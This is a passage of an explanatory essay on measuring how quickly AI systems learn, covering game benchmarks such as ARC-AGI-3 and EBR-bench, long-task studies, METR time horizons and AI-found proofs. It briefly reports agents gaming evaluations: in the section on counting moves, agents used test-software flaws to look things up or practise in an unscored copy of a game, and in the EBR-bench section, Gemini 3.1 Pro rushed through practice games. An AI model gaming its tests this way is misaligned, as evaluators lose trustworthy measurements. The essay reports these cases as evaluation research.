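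Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, found that these features mattered less than the strength of the model. The study compared four versions of an agent. At one end, the agent described the game in ordinary text; at the other, it had to write a program, simplify it and check it against every recorded move. Each version played all 25 public games with two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

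The average score across the versions rose from 34% for GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% for GPT-5.5 at the next effort level up. With the same model and effort, the best and worst versions differed by only 5 to 14 points. The version that checked its program always scored highest, but it used roughly two to three times as much computing as the text version. Requiring a program without the checks lowered GPT-5.5's scores.

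In a follow-up, the text version with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed all 183 public levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, and the version with checks used 55% fewer. These results may conflict less with those of Zeng and colleagues than they appear to, because all of Rodionov's agents had the option to write and run code. A strong model may do this without the harness requirement that a weaker model needs.

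Individual runs also varied widely. One of Rodionov's agents scored 4.76% on r11l with the stronger of the two main models, although the same version had scored 100% with a weaker one. In a run that Rodionov later discarded after a computer failure, an agent took 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61. A high average can hide occasional runs in which an agent fails to abandon a bad idea.

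ARC Prize is wary of harnesses designed for its benchmark because the results partly reflect the designers' intelligence. In early tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on another game, bp35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough and that the harness's strategy did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

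### What the move count leaves out

Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. They often failed, so the cost per completed game was higher, but still far below Astra's. ARC Prize points out that most of this fee paid for the testers' time. The energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

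AI systems could also be much slower than people. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. Rodionov's agents, which used earlier models than Astra, took a median of nearly four and a half hours per game, counting both successes and failures. They used fewer moves partly by thinking for longer, and the score does not penalize thinking time between moves.

The human players had less reason to think for so long, because they earned an extra $5 for each game they completed in a fixed-length session and nothing for saving moves. Astra needed fewer moves than people playing in the ordinary way, but people who could calculate for hours, or who earned more for shorter solutions, might well finish in fewer moves than these players did.

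AI systems, like the rats tested by sight, may have scored badly because the format suited them poorly. People see the game as a picture, but the official test gives models a grid of symbols. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 in several forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received only numbers. It completed the level in 12 to 24 actions with an image, and in six when it could also write programs. The human baseline was about ten. Banwait tried each form only once, so the figures are rough.

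The simplicity of the games matters more to the question of general intelligence. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single surprise is enough to refute a theory. When outcomes are partly random, a failure may just be bad luck. If a sales pitch works half the time and a new one works 70% of the time, a salesperson would need several dozen attempts with the new one to be reasonably sure that it was better. The games also have fixed goals and a clear sign of success. ARC Prize notes that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

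Counting moves also works only if players cannot practise without those moves being counted. In early experiments, Rodionov found that weaknesses in the test software could let an agent look up a game's real name, search the web or start a second copy of the game and experiment there without affecting its score. Rodionov fixed these weaknesses and excluded the affected results.

### Practice on similar games

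A model may also practise during training. A company could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model to play them, as developers can with the older puzzles. The model would then start the test with good habits, such as trying each key once and noting what changed. By Chollet's definition, this practice adds to a system's priors and should lower its measured intelligence, but the action count does not include it.

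ARC Prize tries to limit the problem by keeping most of the games private and making those games unlike the public ones. Its official leaderboard is for general-purpose models not specially prepared for the test. Outsiders have difficulty verifying this for a commercial model, however, and ARC Prize does not discuss Astra's training in its analysis of the model. Zeng and colleagues noted in September that models whose training data predated the public games had scored at most 30% on them in the official harness. Newer models may have learned from the public games or similar ones, but they may also simply be better.

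Entries in the annual competition are easier to examine because their programs are open. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on one graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tests its ideas with short series of moves and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. It does not train on the test games, but Frieder also used a version of the model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on recordings from the same kind of agent.

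Banwait's agent used the same open model under similar limits and scored only 16.53%, so the model's original knowledge cannot explain the difference. Frieder attributes the high score to many separate design and training choices, none of them decisive. Such an agent learns each new game from few moves, but only after people have put considerable effort into preparing it for games of this kind.

### Does quick learning on one test carry over to another?

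Models' scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are only loosely related to their scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggests that learning speed is not a single general ability in machines. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 beat Claude Opus 5 on the puzzles by 92.5% to 90.4% but lost on the games by 7.8% to 30.2%. The test harness may explain this case, since it deleted GPT-5.6's reasoning. A wider gap appeared in the autumn, when Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%.

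The scores agree better among the highest-scoring models. Every model that ARC Prize lists above 90% on the games also scores above 90% on the puzzles. High scores on the puzzles may reflect either quick learning or heavy practice. The games also require a player to decide what to investigate and to remember the results.

Zeng and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules that other researchers released in August 2026. In some of the games, the player tests strings of characters to discover a rule and loses a life for each wrong answer in a quiz. With a basic harness and maximum effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games. At medium effort it won only 11 and lost 96 lives, compared with 19 wins and 34 lost lives in Schema. Astra also learned quickly in these text games, although its performance depended more on reasoning effort than it had with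 the adapter on ARC-AGI-3. Like the ARC games, the DiG-bench games have fixed rules that a player can discover by experiment.

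## Does AI get better with practice?

Practice means finishing a task, starting again and improving because of the earlier attempts. A system that learns a new game in few moves may still play its tenth round no better than its first. ARC Prize stops counting actions when the player wins, so its count cannot show whether the player would do better next time.

Neither a high first score nor a higher score from a newer model is evidence that AI gets better with practice. *Benjamin Ou*, a researcher's profile page at Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, says that in October 2026 leading models won over 90% of their games of Slay the Spire, a computer card game, at its easiest setting. Months earlier, leading models could barely win at all. This compares successive models, so it does not show that any one of them improved by playing.

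A model that completes 15 of a game's 21 objectives on both its first and tenth attempts plays better than one that improves from 4 to 9, but only the second model may have learned. Its gain could still be luck, so the tester needs several runs. The gain could also come from extra computing time, which the tester can check by giving a second copy of the model the same time but no memory of earlier attempts. If the model already knew the answers from its training, it will have trouble pointing to where in the game it found them. If the gain disappears when the game changes slightly, the model has memorised a solution rather than learned a skill.

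Asawa and colleagues applied part of this reasoning in Continual Learning Bench, which covers six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* explains that the benchmark's gain score separates what an agent learned from how strong the underlying model already was. Leaving earlier experience in the context produced higher gain scores than using dedicated memory products.

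### Thirty playthroughs of a board game

Earthborne Rangers is a board game, played mostly with cards, in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI built a benchmark, EBR-bench, around it because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game and because it needs very little spatial reasoning. A model plays the first five in-game days repeatedly. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. The model has the rules, a card database and a map, and it can write notes. It is told that only its last few playthroughs count.

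Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) found no improvement over 30 playthroughs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. All three stayed far below an experienced human player, who had recently completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models did modestly better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores. Epoch AI ran each model only one to three times, so the scores are rough.

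Much of the trouble came from a rule about fatigue. Most games subtract damage from a player's health, but in this one damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck serves as health, time and resources. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds in a day. Random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds. They often pursued an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles in the way, and they kept doing this across playthroughs.

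The models also experimented too little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, based on four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles. Since most playthroughs were for practice, a sensible player would try many types, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as some older models.

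A learner can fail to draw the right lesson or fail to apply it. To distinguish these failures, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. Their scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so better notes alone would not have made them experts. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models could follow explicit steps more easily than they could act on general advice.

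*Guo ら*, Fukai's (2026) Japanese digest of a study by Yingying Guo and colleagues, describes the same weakness in other games. It reports that 32 students played 709 matches across three competitive games. Most gradually stopped taking the move with the largest immediate gain and began to look ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on a measure of how they chose their moves. Four AI agents designed to improve themselves made only brief, intermittent progress. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their games but could not turn their reflections into lasting changes in behaviour.

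### What changed by the autumn

Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark documentation, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, records several changes to the test after July. A model's main score became the better of the last two of its ten playthroughs. The researchers initially repeated each ten-playthrough run ten times, then reduced this to five times from late September.

They also introduced a learning score. One copy of the model plays ten times, eight of them for practice. Another plays only twice and is told that both playthroughs count. The learning score is the first copy's main score minus the second's. A model that reaches 9 objectives without practice and 12 with it has a learning score of 3, while one that reaches 15 either way has a learning score of zero. At the end of July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

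Memory settings had a large effect on scores. Compacting the context earlier, at 250,000 tokens, raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide had added. It lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. Some of the poor play in July may therefore have been due to the set-up as well as the models.

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, reached a similar view on 31 July. It praised the game as a test but concluded that the set-up did not bring out the models' full ability to learn. It also found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditor suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considered keeping useful notes part of the ability the test should measure.

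For a human comparison, the researchers recruited 15 people from their own networks, of whom 13 stayed in the study. They played between 15 July and 15 August 2026 through a text interface much like the one the models used, and earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* summarises a 7 October update in which the researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used it without taking full advantage of it. The best human player had also exploited it.

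Epoch AI considered this a legitimate way to play but banned the card on 22 September, because the benchmark would otherwise mostly test whether a model could find a single trick. Finding the trick may have been a kind of learning if Astra noticed the card's power during play and not while reading the card list, but a perfect score doesn't show which happened. A perfect score also leaves no room to improve, so a model that finds the card in its first playthrough would have a learning score of zero however well it could learn. Removing the card made little difference to the scores of several other leading models.

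By October, models showed clearer signs of learning. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a later analysis that includes models released in November, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's earlier gain seems to contradict this. The most likely explanation is that the gain, which came in only one setting, did not hold up across the test's standard conditions.

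The claim that AI learns "almost as much as humans" rests on an imprecise comparison. Nobody can erase a person's memory and start again, so the human learning score compares each person's first two playthroughs with their last two. Participants knew the first two would not count, which could make them play those less carefully and appear to learn more. Epoch AI reviewed recordings of the human games and saw no one treating the early playthroughs as unimportant. Some participants already knew the game and had less to learn, which could lower the human score.

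Even so, the change since July is large. Models that read their own notes can now do what Epoch looked for and didn't find a few months earlier, without changes to their weights. They have shown this on one game, replayed under the same rules.

### Twelve hours on one task

On 7 July 2026, six days after the first EBR-bench report, the Seed research team at the Chinese technology company ByteDance published a much more optimistic result in *EdgeBench*. The study follows AI agents through 134 tasks, including scientific data analysis, large software projects, optimisation problems, professional documents, formal mathematical proofs and games. Agents have at least 12 hours for each task. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task.

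An agent can test its work as often as it likes in its own workspace. It can also submit the work to a separate program, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The researchers ran five models three times on every task and recorded the best score each run had reached so far. Averaged over all the tasks, the results closely followed a log-sigmoid curve:

score at time t = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

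S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β controls how steep the rise is. With a ceiling of 60 points, a midpoint of two hours and a β of 1, the score is 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 40 after four, 48 after eight and about 53 after sixteen. Each doubling of the time adds about ten points around the midpoint, but later doublings add less and less. The name comes from the curve's S shape when the time axis is logarithmic.

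The curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. When the researchers fitted it to only the first six and a half hours, it predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point. Other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the data support the general shape more strongly than the exact formula. Scores on single tasks stayed flat for hours and then jumped, and the smooth curve appeared only after averaging over many tasks.

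*EdgeBench* also offers an explanation for the log-sigmoid curve. It treats a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part helps the agent solve its neighbours. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. If x is the share already solved, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), which is greatest when half the task is solved. Assuming that each further step in difficulty multiplies the searching required, progress depends on the logarithm of time, which produces the log-sigmoid curve.

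An agent can produce a curve of this shape without learning, though. The best score so far can never fall, so it rises even for an agent that guesses blindly. For example, an agent that forgets every guess might have a constant chance of success per hour on each task, with the chance varying between tasks. If these chances follow an exponential distribution, with many hard tasks and few easy ones, the average share of tasks solved by time t is exactly 1 ÷ (1 + t_mid ÷ t), which is the log-sigmoid curve with β equal to 1.

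Longer runs offer more chances to get lucky, so the researchers tested for this on 17 tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.8 work on each task for 12 hours without a break, and also make six separate two-hour attempts, each with no memory of the others. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. This 6.9-point difference is much better evidence of learning than the curve. But some of it may come from saved work, since anyone who had to throw away a half-built program every two hours would end up with a worse one, even if they remembered every attempt perfectly.

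One run by GPT-5.5 shows how such progress can happen. The agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the original measurements. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. When direct repairs stopped working, it split the problem into parts, used the scores to find the weakest part, and concentrated on it. Later it kept the parts that worked and changed only the rest. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

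*EdgeBench* is best known for its finding that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures learning speed as the points an agent gains in the two hours after its first attempt. The finding is based on 18 tasks on which all the models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

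Starting all the models at the same level is a good way to separate learning from a strong first attempt. But measuring progress by elapsed time does not separate how fast a model learns from how fast it solves problems, which was also true for the adults learning Python. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. The trend cannot last long on this scale, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93, which leaves room for only a few more doublings.

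### Why the July results differed

Both studies tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On ByteDance's tasks, Opus's score rose from 39.0 points after two hours to 51.3 after twelve, and GPT-5.5's rose from 36.8 to 48.4. Neither model got better at Earthborne Rangers in 30 playthroughs.

The difference is partly due to how the researchers kept score. Suppose a player completes 5, 4, 6, 3, 7 and 5 objectives in six playthroughs. The first three average 5 and so do the last three, so the player has not improved, but the best score so far rises from 5 to 6 to 7. The July version of EBR-bench averaged the final playthroughs, whereas EdgeBench recorded the best result so far.

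The tasks also differed in how much earlier work an agent could keep. An agent writing a program can save a good version, change one line and go back if the change makes things worse. In Earthborne Rangers, the board resets and only the notes remain, so the agent has to play well from the start each time. EdgeBench's hidden tests also gave frequent feedback, sometimes on each part of the work, while a poor result in the board game might be due to the deck, a careless move or bad luck many rounds earlier. Developers also train models heavily on programming and data analysis but have probably not trained them on this game.

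The two July results are therefore compatible. Models could improve a piece of work over many hours when they received clear feedback, but they could not yet draw general lessons from one game and apply them in the next.

### One number for a learning curve

An error-decay index would reduce a learning curve to a single number. It is still a proposal, not an established measure. In its simplest form, it is the average fraction by which errors fall from one attempt to the next:

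index = 1 − (errors on the last attempt ÷ errors on the first)^(1 ÷ (attempts − 1))

An agent that never improves has an index of zero. An agent that makes 40 errors on its first attempt and 10 on its fifth has an index of about 29%, while one that goes from 8 errors to 4 over the same number of attempts has an index of about 16%. The second agent makes fewer errors throughout, but the first improves faster. In Earthborne Rangers, the July models fatigued 2.1 cards per round and the expert fatigued 0.6. An agent that went from the models' rate to the expert's over ten playthroughs would have an index of 13%.

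The index separates learning from initial performance, but it assumes that errors fall by the same proportion each time, and learning usually slows down. If an agent makes 40 errors on its first attempt, 20 on its second, 13 on its third and so on (40 divided by the attempt number), its index falls from 50% after two attempts to 33% after five and 23% after ten. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they compared students who had practised for different lengths of time. A fair comparison requires the same number of attempts at equally difficult tasks.

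Errors can also fall because an agent tries less. In the July board-game experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro suffered very little fatigue in playthroughs 21 to 24. Epoch AI explains that it was ending each practice game as quickly as possible so that it could move on to the scored games. An index based on fatigue would have counted this as rapid learning. The index is more informative alongside the score, or if it tracks how often a system repeats a mistake it has already corrected.

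### Can the agent say how it knows?

An agent may give more correct answers after practice without having learned them from its experience. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tested this with Outer Wilds, a video game set in a small solar system. After about 22 minutes, the sun explodes and the game resets, but the player keeps what they know. Knowledge also opens up new places. For example, players can get past an electrical barrier inside one planet once they discover that they can pass through it inside a jellyfish.

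The agent played eight of these loops and kept notes with references to recorded frames of the game. After each loop it answered 164 questions about the game's world. For every answer it had to cite where and when it had learned the fact, or admit that it lacked evidence. Two AI models then judged whether the answer was correct and whether the cited frames supported it. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the player, the results were as follows (a range shows where the judges differed):

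| After loop | Correct answers | Correct and supported by the cited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 18–19 |
| 3 | 34–35 | 21–25 |
| 5 | 39–40 | 25–26 |
| 8 | 44 | 26–30 |

The number of correct answers rose by 20, but the number with support rose by only 8 to 11. At the end, between 59% and 68% of the correct answers had support, down from at least 75% after the first loop. The model may have known some facts about the game from its training, or guessed them. The judges may also have missed some support, because they had no reference pictures and could reject a frame that showed the right object but not its name.

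The agent's other results are also inconsistent. By the end of the third loop, it had discovered nine of the rumours that guide players through the story. It discovered no more after that, but the number of places it had visited continued to rise, from 44 to 57. It answered none of the questions about how to do something, such as passing the electrical barrier. Of the 21 answers that became correct after the third loop, 12 cited only earlier loops. Those 12 may still have been supported, since the agent may have later understood an old observation better or searched its notes more carefully.

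By the end the notes contained 1,046 records. The agent could mark two records as contradictory and decide between them, but it never did. The auditor saw something similar in the board game, where agents added to their notes without correcting them. Yu and Tian ran each version of the agent only once, so another run might have gone quite differently.

### Do the gains carry over?

Practice on one task is most valuable if it helps with others. Researchers from Amazon, TU Dresden and the University of Hannover tested whether it does by having language models improve harnesses for the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games*, published in November 2026, the new harnesses did better on the games the models had used to develop them. The average gain on unfamiliar games was 2.80 points.

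With 2,025 evaluations, the 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35. The data are therefore compatible with either no improvement or a useful one. Making the interval half as wide would take about four times as much independent data. The experiment also tested only one way of carrying lessons forward. ARC Prize had seen the same failure to carry over with a human-designed harness.

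An agent must also keep its old skills while it gains new ones. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents in stages, then retests them on earlier tasks. Some leading agents began to fail tasks they had previously solved, although their weights had not changed and they still had all their earlier tools. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% after the researchers added more helpers. An agent can therefore lose a skill when it has more options to choose from, even without catastrophic forgetting.

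## Does solving hard problems quickly show general intelligence?

A system can solve a hard problem quickly without getting better at the next one, so speed and learning need separate arguments as criteria for general intelligence. The argument for speed starts from the fact that many hard problems are easy with unlimited time. A program of a few lines can list every string of symbols, shortest first, and use a verifier to check whether each one proves a given mathematical statement. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. The same method can find passwords, timetables without clashes and any other solution that a computer can check.

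The program would take far too long to be useful. A proof 1,000 characters long, written with 50 different symbols, is one of about 10^1699 strings of that length. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Given enough time, the program would prove everything that the best mathematician can, but few people would call it intelligent. Newell and Simon held that intelligence lies in choosing well what to try next, and a time limit is a simple way to detect such choices from a system's behavior.

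### A search that runs every program

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a less wasteful kind of exhaustive search. It runs every possible program side by side instead of listing answers. A program of l bits gets a 2^(−l) share of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. Whenever a program produces a candidate answer, the verifier checks it. If running a program on its own and checking its answer would take t steps, Levin's search finds that answer within about 2^l × t steps.

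The program with the smallest product sets the limit. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, l + log₂ t, which is Kt, the measure that Legg and Hutter suggested for bringing time into their definition. Suppose three programs can find a 40-bit password (the lengths are unrealistically short, to keep the numbers small):

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
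| Tries every password in order | 10 | 2^40 | 50 |
| Exploits a weakness in the lock | 25 | 2^12 | 37 |
| Prints the password, which it already contains | 45 | 2^3 | 48 |

Levin's search succeeds within about 2^37 (137 billion) steps, although it spends most of them on useless programs. Trying every password could take 1.1 trillion steps. The measure penalizes the short program for being slow and the fast one for being long, since it has to contain the answer. The program with the best score limits both its length and its running time.

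Levin's search is also optimal in the sense that, as problems of a given kind get larger, its running time stays within a fixed factor of the best program's. But that factor is 2^l, where l is the best program's length in bits. For a program of 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, it is about 10^301. A simple search with no insight into any subject can therefore have the best possible growth rate and still solve nothing of interest. If speed is a sign of intelligence, it has to mean solving actual problems within a human timescale.

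### A machine that looks everything up

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass for a person in an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have written and stored every sensible conversation of that length. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It needs no time to think, and its replies are as good as its programmers could make them. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

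During the hour, the machine would pass a test of learning speed or self-correction as easily as a test of solving speed. The stored conversations would include some in which the judge teaches the machine a new word game and it improves from round to round, and others in which it corrects its own mistakes.

The most common reply is that the table would be too large. If the judge can choose among just 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, 20 turns allow 10^60 different conversations. Storing each one on a single atom would take all the atoms in ten billion Earths. After 30 turns, the conversations would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. A table this large would also be slow. With atoms packed as closely as in a solid, the 20-turn version would be about 25 million kilometres across, and light would take more than a minute to cross it.

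Block answered that he needed only a machine that is possible in principle. If intelligence were just the ability to respond sensibly, such a machine would be intelligent, and Block thinks it plainly would not be. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Legg and Hutter draw the opposite conclusion and accept that a big enough table would score as well as an ingenious program.

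Block's argument works against a definition of intelligence based only on behaviour, but it is much weaker against a test. Testers only examine real machines, and none of these contains 10^60 components of any kind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar argument in a 2011 essay on philosophy and computational complexity, saying that a limit on resources can rule out the table without anyone looking inside the machine. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it cannot be Block's table for long conversations. It can still hold a great many memorised solutions to familiar problems, so a quick answer is much better evidence of intelligence when the problem is new.

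### Elapsed time, computing, cost and copies

"Quickly" can refer to the time on the clock, the total amount of computation or, more loosely, the cost. Developers can also cut the time on the clock by running many copies of a model at once. Claude Fable 5.2 shows how time and cost separate. Its maker, Anthropic, offers a setting that runs the model 2.5 times as fast for double the price, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Customers get the same intelligence either way. The first two rows below use that ratio, and the other figures are made up:

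| Solver | Working at once | Elapsed time | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, ordinary setting | 1 | 10 hours | 1 unit | $100 |
| One copy, fast setting | 1 | 4 hours | about 1 unit | $200 |
| Copies trying different approaches | 100 | 1 hour | 10 units | $1,000 |
| Human expert | 1 | 8 hours | not comparable | $600 |

The hundred copies finish first but use the most computation and cost the most. The single copy on the ordinary setting is the slowest and cheapest of the four. The human expert falls between these two on both time and cost.

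Extra copies help only with work that they can divide. Suppose one hour of a 20-hour task consists of steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies could share the other 19 hours of work and finish it in about a minute, but the whole task would still take slightly more than an hour. A million copies would save only about another minute.

Elapsed time also depends on the harness. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also updated the harness, so the figure combines the gains from the new model and the new harness. As with people, comparing models' speed is of little use unless accuracy is held equal.

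### Tasks that take people a week

The best-known measure linking AI to time is the 50% time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete rather than how fast it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

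METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success. If h is the horizon and t the human time, the curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of succeeding on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

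When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go. METR does not publish the agents' exact times because they vary so much with the set-up and the company running the model. METR also does not count repetition towards a task's length. For example, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in an hour.

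*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's latest update, of 20 November 2026, puts the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about one working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. METR needed harder tasks to measure this because only 31 of the 228 tasks in its previous collection, introduced in January (METR, 2026), took people eight hours or longer, and estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that measurement is becoming more difficult.

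Multiplying the time a task takes people by ten does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

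Most of a model's ability on long tasks depends on having time to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on problems it had to answer without written reasoning, and estimated that its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Its horizon on METR's tasks was about a week. The two sets of tasks were different, so the
comparison is rough, but it suggests that Astra solves the hardest problems by working through many steps rather than seeing the answer at once.

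### Three days and twelve hours

The most striking examples of speed in 2026 come from mathematics. One involves the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. It concerns a computer that must answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits while reading as few of them as possible. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could ever do this by reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary one.

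After T readings, the quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, some bit has a sizeable influence on it. A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. In the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential bit until the value hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, this takes at most a fixed power of T readings, so the quantum computer has no exponential advantage.

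Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, used its research harness to run several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The system had a complete proof during the third day, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. PSI then gave the system related open problems, and the system improved the original result twice while working on them.

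People contributed before and after the AI produced the proof. PSI's staff built the harness and chose the problem, and the proof builds on published ideas from several mathematicians. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August went through the full proof and wrote a more readable version. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he does not know how much of the achievement is due to the harness and how much to the model. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

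The 18 years and the three days measure different things, so the ratio between them, about two thousand to one, is not a difference in speed. The problem stood open for 18 years, during which some people built whole research programmes around it and most mathematicians ignored it. The three days are the elapsed time for a team of copies, and the total computation could vary a great deal with the number of copies.

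A February 2026 result in theoretical physics has a better record of who did what. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely gluons are to scatter in a given way, and had long assumed that one class of these amplitudes was zero. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* recounts how GPT-5.2 proved that they are not zero under certain conditions. According to OpenAI's announcement, human physicists had first worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, which gave very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of the model then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The 12 hours don't include the time spent choosing the question or doing the hand calculations, without which there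 might have been no pattern to spot.

Larger results followed in the autumn, but there is no comparable record of how long they took. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Another was a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no other method can improve on the growth rate of this one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected this kind of result to be nearly as hard as the most famous open problem in his field. The two announcements came seven weeks apart, but the system could have worked for much less time than that.

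### An ordinary day at the office

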